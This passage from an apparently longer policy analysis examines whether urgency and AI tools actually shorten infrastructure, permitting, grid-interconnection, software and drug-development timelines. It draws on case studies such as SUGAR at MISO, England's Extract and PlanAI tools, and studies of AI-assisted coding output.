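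Courts ruled for the authorities in two environmental lawsuits, but only after the terminal had opened. Deutsche Umwelthilfe's lawsuit against the pipeline failed in June 2023, according to CMS (2023), the law firm that represented OGE. Another lawsuit, over the ship's discharges, failed in December 2024, according to the judgment published by Omnilex (2024). Rulings against the authorities could not have undone the construction or the earlier discharges.

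### A power line that stayed slow

Bundesregierung's *Our country is capable of new beginnings at a rapid speed* reports that Chancellor Olaf Scholz spoke of a "new German pace" at the gas terminal's opening in 2022. Germany has been slower to build SuedLink, a power line of about 700 kilometres that it needs to carry wind power from its northern coast to the industrial south. The builders originally planned to finish the line in 2022 but now expect to finish at the end of 2028.

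Much of the delay came from the governing parties' decision in 2015, after protests along the route, to give underground cables priority over overhead lines. Engineers had to redo large parts of the plan, and the change added billions of euros to the cost of Germany's main power lines, according to IWR Online's *SuedLink* (2026). Construction began in 2023. The national network regulator had allowed some preparatory work from December 2022 but did not approve the last section until October 2025, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Milestone* (2025).

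SuedLink is a far larger project than the gas terminal, so the comparison is not entirely fair. Boring SuedLink's tunnel under the Elbe took 16 months, longer than the whole terminal took. Even with instant permits, the line would have needed years of construction. But the six years of delay had more to do with who would be disrupted and who would benefit. The terminal occupied one industrial port and was expected to supply gas before the first winter. SuedLink crosses six states, and many people along the route face years of digging for power that will go to customers elsewhere.

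Cheaper underground cables might have avoided the replanning, but only if they had been available before the dispute began.

### Power stations beside data centres

AI companies have had both the urgency and the money to move fast. Connecting a data centre to the American grid can take as long as seven years, according to *Bypassing the Grid* by Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects. Many developers have decided to build their own power plants, mostly gas-fired, and connect to the grid later or never.

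xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, shows how fast this can be. A lawsuit by the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, alleges that xAI and a subsidiary installed gas turbines at Southaven, Mississippi, between August and December 2025 without air permits. By April 2026 the site had at least 27 turbines with a capacity of at least 495 megawatts, according to the complaint, as Stan (2026) reports in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. Steward Creek's first phase is only slightly larger, and its developer has been trying to build it since 2019.

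Opening early is worth far more to the data centre than to the solar farm. Suppose a 500-megawatt data centre earns $5 billion a year, and its own turbines cost $1 billion more than grid power would. About ten weeks of earlier operation would cover the extra cost. A 600-megawatt solar farm that runs at a quarter of its capacity and sells power at $40 per megawatt-hour earns only about $50 million a year. The solar farm also needs the grid to reach its customers, so it could not bypass the queue even with unlimited money.

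Most data centres that plan to bypass the grid have not done so yet. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reports that in March 2026, data centres worldwide had about 2 gigawatts of on-site gas power in operation and another 114 gigawatts planned, of which about 7.5 were under construction. Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, an update of Cleanview's earlier count, reports that 59 data centres in the United States plan to build their own power. They have about 90 gigawatts of capacity, more than a quarter of all planned capacity.

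One obstacle is a shortage of gas turbines. If factories can make 100 turbines a year and customers want 200, a rich company can outbid the others, but someone else then goes without. Higher prices lead to more turbines only once manufacturers expand. Substitutes also add supply. Developers have turned to generators mounted on trucks and turbines designed for aircraft or cruise ships, according to E&E News' *Data centers increasingly turn to off-grid gas*. But on-site plants still need transformers and other electrical equipment, which were already becoming a constraint on grid projects.

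Permits have proved harder to avoid. Mississippi's regulator told xAI in July 2025 that its turbines were exempt because they sat on trailers and each would stay less than a year. A federal judge disagreed in October 2026, ruling that the plant is not a "mobile source" under the Clean Air Act and letting the NAACP's lawsuit continue. The Trump administration had asked to step in and have the case dismissed, according to Law360's *DOJ Wants NAACP's Air Permit Suit Against XAI Tossed*, but the court refused.

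Smog is one of the main concerns. The NAACP estimates that the turbines could release roughly 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year, according to Stan. The NAACP is asking the court for pollution controls and for penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted one violation per turbine, the maximum would be about $3.4 million a day. The data centre in the example above would earn about four times that amount. Neighbours have filed a separate lawsuit over noise, which xAI and its parent company SpaceX say is legally flawed, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*.

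In February 2026 Thomas reported that Google was building large data centres quickly without on-site gas. xAI's use of on-site gas moved part of the delay from the grid queue to the courts, and part of the burden to people who live nearby.

### Why ordinary projects rarely move this fast

These cases are famous because they were fast, so they cannot show how often urgency speeds up a project. Slower projects under similar pressure suggest that it often doesn't. Sanofi and GSK developed their vaccine during the same pandemic as Moderna, SuedLink went through the same energy crisis as the gas terminal, and developers had not started building most of the planned on-site power.

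The fast projects also had unusual support. Tens of thousands of people volunteered for vaccine trials, and Germany's federal, state and local authorities all wanted the terminal before winter. xAI had less support, but it didn't need most of its neighbours' consent and could keep most of the profit. A typical power line has neither broad support nor a single owner who gains enough to cover the cost of every delay.

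Some of the speed also came from giving a few projects most of the available attention. Officials cannot assign 1,000 people to every solar farm, and a chancellor cannot take a personal interest in each one. AI could make it much easier to give many projects this kind of attention. It could review trial data within days, prepare thousands of pages of applications, and look for alternative suppliers when a part is scarce. It could also prepare designs and site studies before a crisis begins. Having such work ready helped both Moderna and the builders at Wilhelmshaven. If AI made governments richer, they could afford to finance more factories that might turn out to be useless.

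The remaining conditions were political choices. American officials accepted that they might pay for vaccines that failed, and rich countries chose to supply their own citizens first. German legislators decided that getting gas before winter mattered more than an environmental assessment, and Mississippi's regulator let xAI run turbines without the usual permits. AI could estimate the consequences of each choice, but someone with authority would still have to make it and either accept the downsides or impose them on others.

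## Trials of AI in grid studies, permitting and public objections

Germany could assign 1,000 people to one gas terminal, but a grid operator with hundreds of applications must divide its engineers among them. Since 2024, grid operators and planning offices have tried using AI and other automation to do more of the routine work. They have usually measured the time saved on single tasks, and rarely how much sooner projects get permits or power plants start operating.

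### How a power-flow study works

Before a new plant connects, engineers calculate how much power every line on the grid would then carry. Nobody chooses the route that electricity takes. It divides among all the available paths, and more of it takes the paths that oppose it least. In a simplified calculation called DC power flow, the power along a line from point i to point j is

P = (θᵢ − θⱼ) / x

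Here θ is the voltage angle at each point, which is how far the voltage's cycle there is ahead of or behind the rest of the grid. The line's reactance, x, is its opposition to alternating current. The power arriving at each point must also equal the power leaving it. This gives one linear equation per point, and a computer can solve thousands of them almost instantly.

Suppose identical lines join three places, A, B and C, in a triangle. A power plant at A sends 150 megawatts to a city at C. The direct path has half the reactance of the path through B, so 100 megawatts take the direct line and 50 go through B. A developer wants to build a 90-megawatt solar farm at B. A third of its power, 30 megawatts, would reach the city through A, so the line from A to C would carry 130 megawatts. If that line's limit is 120 megawatts, the solar farm would overload a line it isn't connected to.

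Engineers also check what would happen if equipment failed. If the line from B to C broke, all 240 megawatts would flow through the line from A to C, which is twice that line's limit. A real study repeats this test for thousands of possible failures. Engineers then check the worst cases with the full AC equations, which include voltage and are not linear. Sometimes the software finds no solution, and someone has to work out whether the model has a mistake or the grid really cannot carry the power.

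Most of this work follows fixed rules, which is why software can do it. Westphal (2025), in *Accelerating the Interconnection Process with Advanced Software and Automation*, sets out the automated sequence at MISO, the Midwestern grid operator:

1. Build a model of the future grid from planning data, earlier projects in the queue and the new applications.
2. Run the DC calculation to find likely overloads, and verify them with the AC equations.
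3. Choose an upgrade for each problem and divide its cost among the projects.
4. Add the upgrades to the model and repeat the calculation until the problems disappear.

### Ten days instead of two years at MISO

SUGAR, a program from Pearl Street Technologies in Pittsburgh, runs these steps. It has its own power-flow solver (ESIG, *Speeding up Interconnection Studies*, 2025) and chooses upgrades by rules that MISO and the company wrote in advance. It is therefore closer to conventional engineering software than to a chatbot.

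FERC commissioner David Rosner wrote to grid operators that SUGAR had reproduced a manual study that took nearly two years "in just 10 days, arriving at largely similar results", according to pv magazine USA's *Grid operator PJM enters collaboration to streamline interconnection applications* (2025). In MISO's own test on its 2021 projects, SUGAR found more than 99 percent of the problems the existing software had identified. Agreement between two programs does not prove that both are right, since they may use the same faulty data. Repeating an old study is also probably easier than doing a new one, because engineers have already corrected many of the inputs.

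The whole process has not sped up nearly as much. MISO delayed its 2023 group of projects, totaling 123 gigawatts, into 2025 partly to see whether the software would help, according to RTO Insider's *2023 Queue Cycle Delayed into 2025 as MISO Seeks Software Help*. MISO used SUGAR to finish the first phase for its 2022 group in July 2025. But RTO Insider's *MISO’s 2022 and 2023 Queue Study Cycles Delayed Again* reports that both groups fell behind schedule again while MISO was producing results with the new process, and its *MISO Pushes Interconnection Queue Timelines Back Again* reports that the 2025 group was also delayed.

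One reason is that MISO has automated only the first of three study phases. Its official schedule is 373 days: about 100 for the first phase, 105 for the second, 60 for the third and 108 for negotiating the agreement. If the first phase took no time, the whole schedule would be 1.37 times as fast. In practice, groups take three to four years. Westphal attributes much of the delay to developers who withdrew late from the 2019 to 2021 groups. The resulting restudies also held up later groups, because engineers needed to know which earlier plants to include in the model. Campbell and colleagues found that restudies were still causing delays in 2026, and that MISO had changed its rules to require standardized data from developers.

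MISO's *Answer of the Midcontinent Independent System Operator, Inc* (2026), a filing to FERC, describes SUGAR as producing study results in "record quick time" but claims large time savings only for the initial phases. The filing also describes a separate fast lane for urgently needed power plants, which FERC accepted in July 2025. Within about ten months, 25 projects totalling roughly 11 gigawatts had completed agreements through it. This rule change disadvantages other projects. Campbell and colleagues report that MISO assigns fast-lane projects, most of which burn fuel, some of the same grid capacity as projects in the ordinary queue.

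In October 2025, 404 generating units in MISO, totaling 59 gigawatts, had signed agreements but were not yet operating. If studies sped up and construction did not, that backlog would grow.

Automated studies might help more by changing what developers do. If a developer could run MISO's calculation before applying and learn that a site needs a $50 million upgrade, it could choose another site. That would avoid a late withdrawal and the need to restudy the rest of the group. Campbell and colleagues think automation will succeed only if customers can see how the operator reached its results and reproduce them.

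### SPP and PJM

In June 2025, the Southwest Power Pool (SPP) announced a partnership with the Japanese company Hitachi to cut the time needed to analyse connection requests by up to 80 percent, according to T&D World's *SPP and Hitachi Partner to Develop Advanced AI Solution* (2025). ChannelLife US reported that the partners expected complete studies to take less than 12 months instead of 18 to 27. A 12-month study would be 33 to 56 percent shorter than today's, so even the partners' targets suggest that total study time would fall by a smaller percentage than analysis time.

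SPP announced in September 2025 that it had cleared its study backlog, which it called a top priority (SPP, 2025). Hitachi's system could not have contributed much, because the partnership was only three months old. Campbell and colleagues credit a more efficient process and other automation tools. SPP's quarterly report for early 2026 still lists groups of projects dating back to 2018 as active or pending (SPP, 2026), so clearing the studies did not finish all the work.

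PJM uses AI at an earlier step, when HyperQ, a tool from Alphabet's Tapestry project, reads applications, checks them against the requirements and flags errors. Some applications are 6,000 pages long, and Latitude Media's *Tapestry is using AI to help PJM clear its interconnection backlog* reports that HyperQ does in minutes a kind of task that normally takes weeks. The tool had its first large test in 2026, when developers submitted more than 800 applications, according to PJM (2026). PJM plans to evaluate its effect during this first cycle. Finding errors early could save a developer from losing years to a mistake like naming the wrong power line, so the benefit may be larger than the reading time saved.

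### Drafting environmental reviews

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government research centre, is building PermitAI, a collection of datasets and AI tools for environmental reviews. The tools search past reviews, sort public comments and draft new text. The laboratory and OpenAI also developed a test of whether AI coding agents could draft sections of an environmental impact statement (PNNL, 2026). The agents had to read technical reports hundreds of pages long, compare information across sources and write drafts that met legal and technical criteria, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI and PNNL test AI agents on NEPA drafting work*.

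According to the Department of Energy, nineteen experts judged that the agents could save one to five hours per subsection, or up to about 15 percent of drafting time. These are potential savings estimated from sample tasks, and they are modest. The median impact statement takes 2.2 years. If drafting took a third of that time, cutting it by 15 percent would save about 40 days, making the whole process 1.05 times as fast. Better agents could save more, but an agency would still have to collect field data, hear from the public and check the draft. Missing or invented evidence could give opponents a reason to sue.

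### Extract and the digitisation of English planning records

More detailed measurements are available for England's Extract tool, which turns scanned planning documents into digital maps and records. Officials use these records to check, for example, whether a tree is legally protected or a house is in a conservation area. When the government launched Extract in 2025, it said the tool needed three minutes for a document that took people one to two hours, according to Marketing Stockport's *AI tool launched to help address planning delays*. That implies a speed-up of 20 to 40 times.

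The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, the government team behind Extract, later tested the tool on 413 documents and observed planning staff using it. Its *Extract evaluation* estimates that the tool cuts total staff time by only about half. The AI produces a draft in two minutes on average, but a person then needs 5 to 20 minutes to correct a good draft and much longer to correct a bad one. About two thirds of drafts need only minor edits. If those save 75 percent of the usual time and the rest save nothing, the average saving is 50 percent. The true saving could be higher, since even a poor draft usually contains something useful.

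| Type of record | Drafts with a good map |
|---|---|
| Conservation areas | 81–89% |
| Tree preservation orders | 58–72% |
| Article 4 directions, which remove some automatic rights to build | 40–58% |

Older documents and rural maps cause more errors because they have fewer features that match a modern map. Results also vary between attempts. When the team ran each document three times, 64 percent produced a good draft every time and 78 percent at least once. Extract did better than people at some clerical work. It recorded the date of a tree preservation order correctly in 93 percent of cases, compared with 66 percent for existing records, in which staff had often left the date blank.

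The evaluation does not estimate the cost of errors. A conservation-area map counts as "good" if it overlaps the original by at least 80 percent, so without human correction the boundary could still put a house on the wrong side. The owner might then build without the necessary permission, or pay for an application that the law does not require. Staff therefore have to review the maps, which also explains why the tool saves much less time than the launch figures suggested.

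An average council saves about 255 hours, or seven weeks of one person's work. Most of this is a one-off gain from digitising old records. Councils should find it easier to use other planning software afterwards, but the law firm Browne Jacobson doubts that Extract alone will "slash planning delays". The evaluation did not measure how long applicants wait for a decision.

### Reading public comments and deciding applications

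Another English tool, PlanAI, summarises what residents write in public consultations. In its first trial, it processed responses to three live consultations around Cambridge in 16 minutes. Cambridge City Council's *Harnessing the power of AI to transform planning consultations* (2025) gives two figures for how long the same work takes by hand, 18.5 hours and more than 60 hours. Using the lower figure, PlanAI was about 70 times as fast.

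Five more planning authorities then tried it and cut the time taken by around 90 percent, according to MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026). This roughly tenfold speed-up is still very useful but far below the first result. Saving even 60 hours of reading makes little difference to the date of a plan that takes years to prepare. Officers may use the time to read difficult responses more carefully or talk to residents, which could improve the plan without speeding it up.

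A newer prototype is meant to speed up the decisions themselves. It sorts householders' applications for work such as loft conversions, summarises them and gives the planning officer an initial assessment. The aim is to cut the average decision time from eight weeks to four, according to the UK government's *AI tool to slash planning decision times* (2026). Neighbours normally have 21 days to comment, so a four-week decision would leave about a week after comments close. Barnet, Camden and Dorset are testing the prototype, and councils elsewhere should get it from 2027, according to Digital Watch's *UK expands AI-powered planning tools across England*.

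### AI-written objections

Opponents of a project can use AI too. The Negotiator's *‘Supercharged’ AI-created nimbyism to jam planning* reports that a service called Objector charges £45 to scan a planning application, find possible grounds for objection and write letters and speeches, and that a competitor charges £99 for a letter. Objector's founders, a couple in Kent, developed it after spending hundreds of hours opposing a local project. They say it helps people who cannot afford a planning consultant. It may well help them, and some of the objections it finds will be valid.

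Councils have already had to deal with some bad ones:

- One resident sent more than 500 emails, apparently written by AI, against new homes in the Midlands. They included an error-filled 160-page report on the developer's 35-page transport statement, according to longwall's *How AI is slowing down the planning system*.
- A planning law firm found objections that cited earlier cases and appeal decisions that did not exist, as Briefly's *AI-powered nimbyism could grind UK planning system to a halt, experts warn* reports.
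- A property company's chief executive pleaded guilty to using AI to write objections to a London nightclub from invented neighbours. The penalty was a conditional discharge and small payments, according to Murray, in *Councils need to prepare for objection letters from neighbours that don’t exist*.

English councils say that AI-written planning comments are becoming more common, according to the Planning Advisory Service's *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations*. The service has responded with instructions for AI systems to direct users to relevant planning policies. The warning that objections could halt the planning system is still a prediction. The known cases do not show how many objections AI writes nationally or how many weeks they add to a decision.

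A simple queueing formula shows why planners worry anyway. If cases arrive at random and one officer handles them in turn, the average time from arrival to decision is

W = 1 / (c − a)

where c is the number of cases the officer can handle per week and a is the number that arrive. With a capacity of ten and nine arrivals, a case takes one week. If longer objections reduce capacity to 9.2, it takes five weeks. If AI then helps the officer to handle 12 cases a week, it takes about two days. When an office is nearly full, small changes in workload have a large effect on waiting times, in both directions.

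Mass comments to national regulators are an older problem. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments on a 2017 US internet rule were fake. Officials can group identical comments and answer them together, but language models can word each comment differently and raise different points. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which President Trump signed on 3 December 2026, could encourage such comments because, by Joule Post's account, it lets people sue over an environmental review only if they commented on it. Officials might then need PermitAI's sorting tools just to keep up with the volume.

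AI could also make it cheaper to apply for a permit or grid connection. Small builders can use it to avoid expensive consultants, according to the RICS Land Journal. This could lengthen queues, depending on what else an application costs. Householders may apply for more extensions if the paperwork is nearly free, but cheaper paperwork should attract far fewer speculative solar projects to PJM's queue, because developers still need land and large deposits to join it.

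### What existing AI could do for energy

The International Energy Agency (IEA) report *AI and climate change* estimates that AI would cut carbon dioxide emissions by 1,400 million tonnes in 2035 if today's applications spread through the whole energy system, a scenario it calls the Widespread Adoption Case. That is about 4 percent of the world's 2024 emissions from burning fuel. The IEA's *AI for energy optimisation and innovation* estimates that AI could also save power plants up to $110 billion a year and free as much as 175 gigawatts of transmission capacity on existing lines.

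The extra transmission capacity matters most for slow projects because it could make construction unnecessary. A line can safely carry more power on a cold, windy day than on a hot, still one. If software predicts those conditions well, an operator can sometimes use the existing line more fully instead of building another. But many regulated utilities earn a fixed return on what they invest in equipment, which gives them a reason to prefer building a new one. *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026) identifies this incentive as a barrier to using AI.

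The IEA produced its estimates by scaling up results from individual case studies to whole sectors. It assumed that companies would overcome many of the barriers to adoption, though it allowed for differences in digital infrastructure between regions. It left out any discoveries that AI might make, so the estimates do not cover the effects of superhuman research speed. The agency adds that there is "currently no momentum" that would ensure widespread adoption, and that the effect in 2035 could be marginal without it. Some savings could also disappear if, for instance, people switched from public transport to self-driving cars.

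Emissions from data centres would offset part of the climate benefit. In the IEA's main projection, they equal about a quarter of the potential saving in 2035. If savings rise in proportion to adoption, offsetting them would require a quarter of the adoption in the Widespread Adoption Case, or a third if data centres grow as fast as in the agency's highest case.

Spencer and Singh's newer estimate is a saving of 13.5 exajoules of energy by 2035, roughly 3 percent of current consumption. They report that most successes so far are individual case studies. In an IEA survey, energy companies named a lack of digital skills as the greatest barrier. Access to data is another problem because open-data policies cover only 10 percent of the world's electricity consumption.

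### Evidence on completed projects

The evidence for these tools is strongest where someone other than the seller has measured the result, and weakest where the figure is only a target:

| Tool | Strongest evidence of time saved | Who produced it | Effect on completed projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUGAR | First-phase study repeated in 10 days | Agency report by the grid operator, endorsed by a regulator | Not measured; an outside review found continuing delays |
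| Extract | About half of staff time | Agency report by the team that built it | Not measured |
| PlanAI | About 90 percent of analysis time at five authorities | Agency report | Not measured |
| PermitAI | Up to 15 percent of drafting time | Agency report based on expert estimates | Not measured |
| HyperQ | Minutes instead of weeks | Description of the tool in the trade press | PJM is evaluating it |
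| Hitachi's system for SPP | Up to 80 percent of analysis time | Vendor and operator's target | None yet |
| Householder prototype | Four weeks instead of eight | Government target | Early testing |

Campbell and colleagues wrote the outside review of SUGAR for a clean-energy trade group and did not isolate the software's effect. MISO also capped the size of its queue and tightened its entry requirements in the same period. If waits become shorter, it will be hard to tell which change was responsible.

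A better trial would compare similar projects with and without the tool, and follow all of them until they opened or failed. It would count withdrawals, restudies, appeals and errors as well as time. For household planning applications, this would be fairly easy. A council could choose at random which applications the AI assesses first, and have a second officer decide some of them without seeing its assessment. That would also show whether officers were simply copying the AI. The number of applications needed in each group is roughly

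n = 16σ² / δ²

where σ is the typical variation in waiting time (its standard deviation) and δ is the smallest improvement worth detecting. This gives an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement of that size. If waits vary by four weeks and the council wants to detect a one-week improvement, it needs 256 applications in each group.

Grid connections are much harder to test. If waits vary by 24 months and the trial must detect a six-month improvement, the formula again gives 256 projects per group. But projects in the same cluster share a study, so a delay to one usually delays the others. If each cluster has 100 projects and their waits have a correlation of 0.3, the required number of projects rises by a factor of 1 + 99 × 0.3, or about 31. Each group would then need nearly 80 clusters. If six regional operators each started one cluster a year, supplying both groups would take about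 26 years.

Operators could learn sooner by introducing the software at different times and comparing trends before and after, although other reforms could still distort the comparison. They would also need consistent records of what happens after the studies. MISO has launched a public tracker of when plants expect to start operating, and PJM now has staff following projects after they sign their agreements. With those dates, researchers could at least check whether the days software saves in a study are later lost to longer waits for transformers or permits.

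## Whether faster AI work has produced more finished output

Grid operators and planning offices have not yet tracked whether their AI tools lead to more completed projects. Software and medicine have longer records. AI has already sped up coding in software and molecule design in medicine, both early steps, so researchers can compare those gains with each field's finished output.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

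In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a target of doubling their output within a year by using AI. The measure was pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code that colleagues normally review before accepting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

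The estimate of AI's contribution comes from comparing the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change for colleagues whose use stayed the same in those months. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use, reaching 1.46 times its earlier level. The rest of the doubling in output occurred among all developers at about the same time, and either better AI models or other changes at the company may have caused it. The 1.46 figure is also uncertain because developers chose when to start. Two alternative methods gave increases of only 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant at the 5 percent level, though these methods tend to understate an effect that grows over time.

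The extra pull requests seem to contain real work. The median size grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes also grew faster than routine maintenance. These figures don't measure the extra code's value to customers.

Human review did not keep pace with the growth in code. The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent. These figures imply that about nine times as many pull requests as before had no human review. AI reviewers filled much of the gap, covering 84 percent of pull requests by the end, up from 19 percent. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but some defects take much longer to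 appear.

The same shift is less clear in other data. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organisations and found that people typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written pull requests than of other pull requests, with a median gap of 8 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for it.

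### From lines of code to downloads

A pull request is still an intermediate step. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026) tracked the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, through to software releases. They studied three kinds of tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as someone types; interactive agents, which write code alongside a developer; and autonomous agents, which complete assigned tasks alone. They matched each person who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because many developers in the same year might have been using AI privately.

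The table adds up their estimates for the 21 to 30 weeks after adoption across the three kinds of tool. The last column gives the pass-through from each step to the next.

| Output per developer | Compared with before AI | Increase | Share of the previous row's increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 times | 1,628% | – |
| Files changed | 3.9 times | 290% | 18% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times | 179% | 62% |
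| Pull requests | 2.5 times | 148% | 83% |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times | 53% | 36% |
| Releases | 1.3 times | 31% | 58% |

Commits are a better starting point than lines of code because AI often writes wordier code than people do. Seventeen percent of the increase in commits appears in releases. This figure is slightly low because autonomous agents make commits but cannot publish releases. Excluding them from both counts raises it to 21 percent.

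People may adopt a tool just as they start a busy period, which would exaggerate its effect. Demirer and colleagues checked this with two tools that do not use AI. They found no lasting increase in commits for one and a lasting 23 percent increase for the other, so this bias could explain only a small part of the gain. But the release figures may understate AI's effect, because they cover only developers who had published a release in the weeks before adoption and miss anyone who published for the first time because of AI.

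The pattern fits the weak-link models described earlier. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort in the next, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assumed for the whole economy. They also estimate that the earlier stage's output has a weight of 75 percent. Putting these values into the earlier formula for infinite productivity gives

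(1/(1 − 0.75))^(0.25/0.75) = 4^(1/3) ≈ 1.59

An unlimited supply of code would therefore raise the next stage's output by at most 59 percent. But that estimate is based on the use of autocomplete, which helps only with writing code. Interactive agents raised the number of files changed by 187 percent, far above that limit, probably because they also do part of the work in later stages.

More software has reached the app stores. Developers released between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome browser extensions rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in 2026. Releases on Google's Android store partly recovered after a long decline.

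Use of new apps has not grown in step with their number. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months, and the totals were flat or falling on all three stores. The share of new iPhone apps with at least ten ratings fell from about 21 to 14 percent. These figures are not enough to support their conclusion that the extra apps have also failed to give people a better match for their tastes. If the number of new apps doubled over the same period, the number that reached ten ratings still rose by a third. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use.

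### AI-designed drugs in the pipeline

AI has shortened the first stage of drug development. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports that Insilico Medicine, which designs drugs with AI, got from the start of a project to a candidate for preclinical testing in 12 to 18 months instead of the usual two and a half to four years. The clinical trials that follow take far longer. Applied Clinical Trials (2026), citing the health-data company IQVIA, reports that their median total duration was 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025.

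At the midpoint of each range, AI saves two years out of about 13, which makes the process 1.18 times as fast. Instant design would make it 1.33 times as fast. Both figures are slightly too high because they leave out the laboratory and animal tests between choosing a candidate and starting trials.

AI could also help by producing drug candidates that fail less often. ProMarket describes a Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen AI-discovered molecules. Between 80 and 90 percent succeeded in phase 1 safety trials, against a historical norm of about half. In phase 2, the first real test of whether a drug works, about 40 percent succeeded, which is normal for the industry. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports similar results for small drug companies. With AI, their phase 1 success rate was 75 percent, well above that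 of comparable projects, but their phase 2 rate was no different.

How much this helps depends on the baseline. By ProMarket's figures, 34 of every 100 AI-discovered candidates would reach phase 3 instead of 20. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) cites US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) figures that put the usual pass rates at about 70 percent in phase 1 and 33 percent in phase 2. Against those rates, raising phase 1 success to 75 percent would bring only 25 of every 100 candidates to phase 3 instead of 23. The kind of project also matters. Roland reports that most of the AI projects designed a molecule, typically for a biological target scientists already knew, and such projects may be more likely to succeed from the start.

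There have also been failures. Verge Genomics' candidate for the nerve disease ALS did not get beyond an early-stage trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*).

No drug that AI discovered or designed had full FDA approval by October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). The closest candidate, Takeda's psoriasis pill zasocitinib, shows how long the later stages take:

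- **Around 2016:** Nimbus Therapeutics and Schrödinger began designing it, as IntuitionLabs reports.
- **End of 2022:** Takeda bought it for $4 billion, according to BioSpace's *Takeda’s $4B Nimbus Bet Pays Off*.
- **June 2026:** It beat an approved rival in a direct comparison, as Gardner (2026) reports in *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test*.
- **March 2027:** The FDA's decision is due, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

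Even if the FDA approves the drug on time, it will have taken about eleven years. It is also a disputed example of AI discovery, because its designers relied heavily on physics simulations and chose a target that others had already validated.

### Could better candidates shorten the trials?

A trial of a more effective drug needs fewer patients to show that the drug works. By the sample-size formula used earlier, doubling the effect cuts the number of patients in each group to a quarter. Suppose a trial needs 800 patients, enrols 40 a month and follows each one for a year. It would take 32 months. If the drug had twice the effect, the trial would need only 200 patients and could finish in 17 months, still including the year of follow-up.

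The need to detect rare side effects limits how small trials can be. If a side effect affects one patient in 1,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has a 95 percent chance of including at least one case, compared with 18 percent if it gives the drug to 200. HCPLive's *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?* (2026) reports that the phase 3 evidence for zasocitinib covers nearly 3,000 people, so regulators may still expect large trials for drugs that many people will take for years.

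AI might save more time between and around the trials. IQVIA (2026) attributes slow development mainly to slow enrolment, long trials and the gaps between them. Software could search medical records for eligible patients, or prepare the next trial while the current one is running. Vaccine makers overlapped their trials in 2020, but governments shared the financial risk. So far, the gains in drug design have not shortened development across the industry. But drugs that finished a ten-year process in 2025 entered trials around 2015, before today's AI existed, so the recent figures could hardly show an improvement.

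### Access, occasional use and reorganised work

Programmers have adopted AI unusually quickly. By the end of 2024, AI was helping to write about a third of new software functions in the United States, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, which describes a study of 30 million contributions to Python software projects. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) says coding agents moved into everyday practice in the first half of 2025. It also cites a 2026 survey in which more than 70 percent of developers said they used AI every day.

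Access to AI does little by itself to increase output. Every developer at the company that He and colleagues studied could use AI without a spending limit, and by early 2026 only a few dozen worked without it. The lightest users gained nothing, while the heaviest quarter produced about three times as many pull requests. Heavy use may partly result from high productivity, because people with more work to do have more reason to use the tools. The gain was 44 percent in newer codebases but only 12 percent, and not statistically significant, in those from before 2022. Much of the world's business software is old, so an average firm might gain less.

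The company went further than most by reorganising its work. It used AI to review pull requests and allowed some to be approved automatically, and managers returned to writing code. Spending on its main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month within nine months.

Other businesses have changed less, and most executives in the survey mentioned earlier had seen no effect from AI on productivity or employment. Roland reports that most AI deals in the drug industry in 2025 were for discovery, which comes before the trials that take most of the time.

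### Lasting limits or slow adjustment?

Two things could plausibly explain why faster early steps have so far led to little extra finished output. The later steps may impose lasting limits, or people may need more time to adjust. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, leans towards slow adjustment and compares most current use of AI to putting an electric motor in a factory built for steam.

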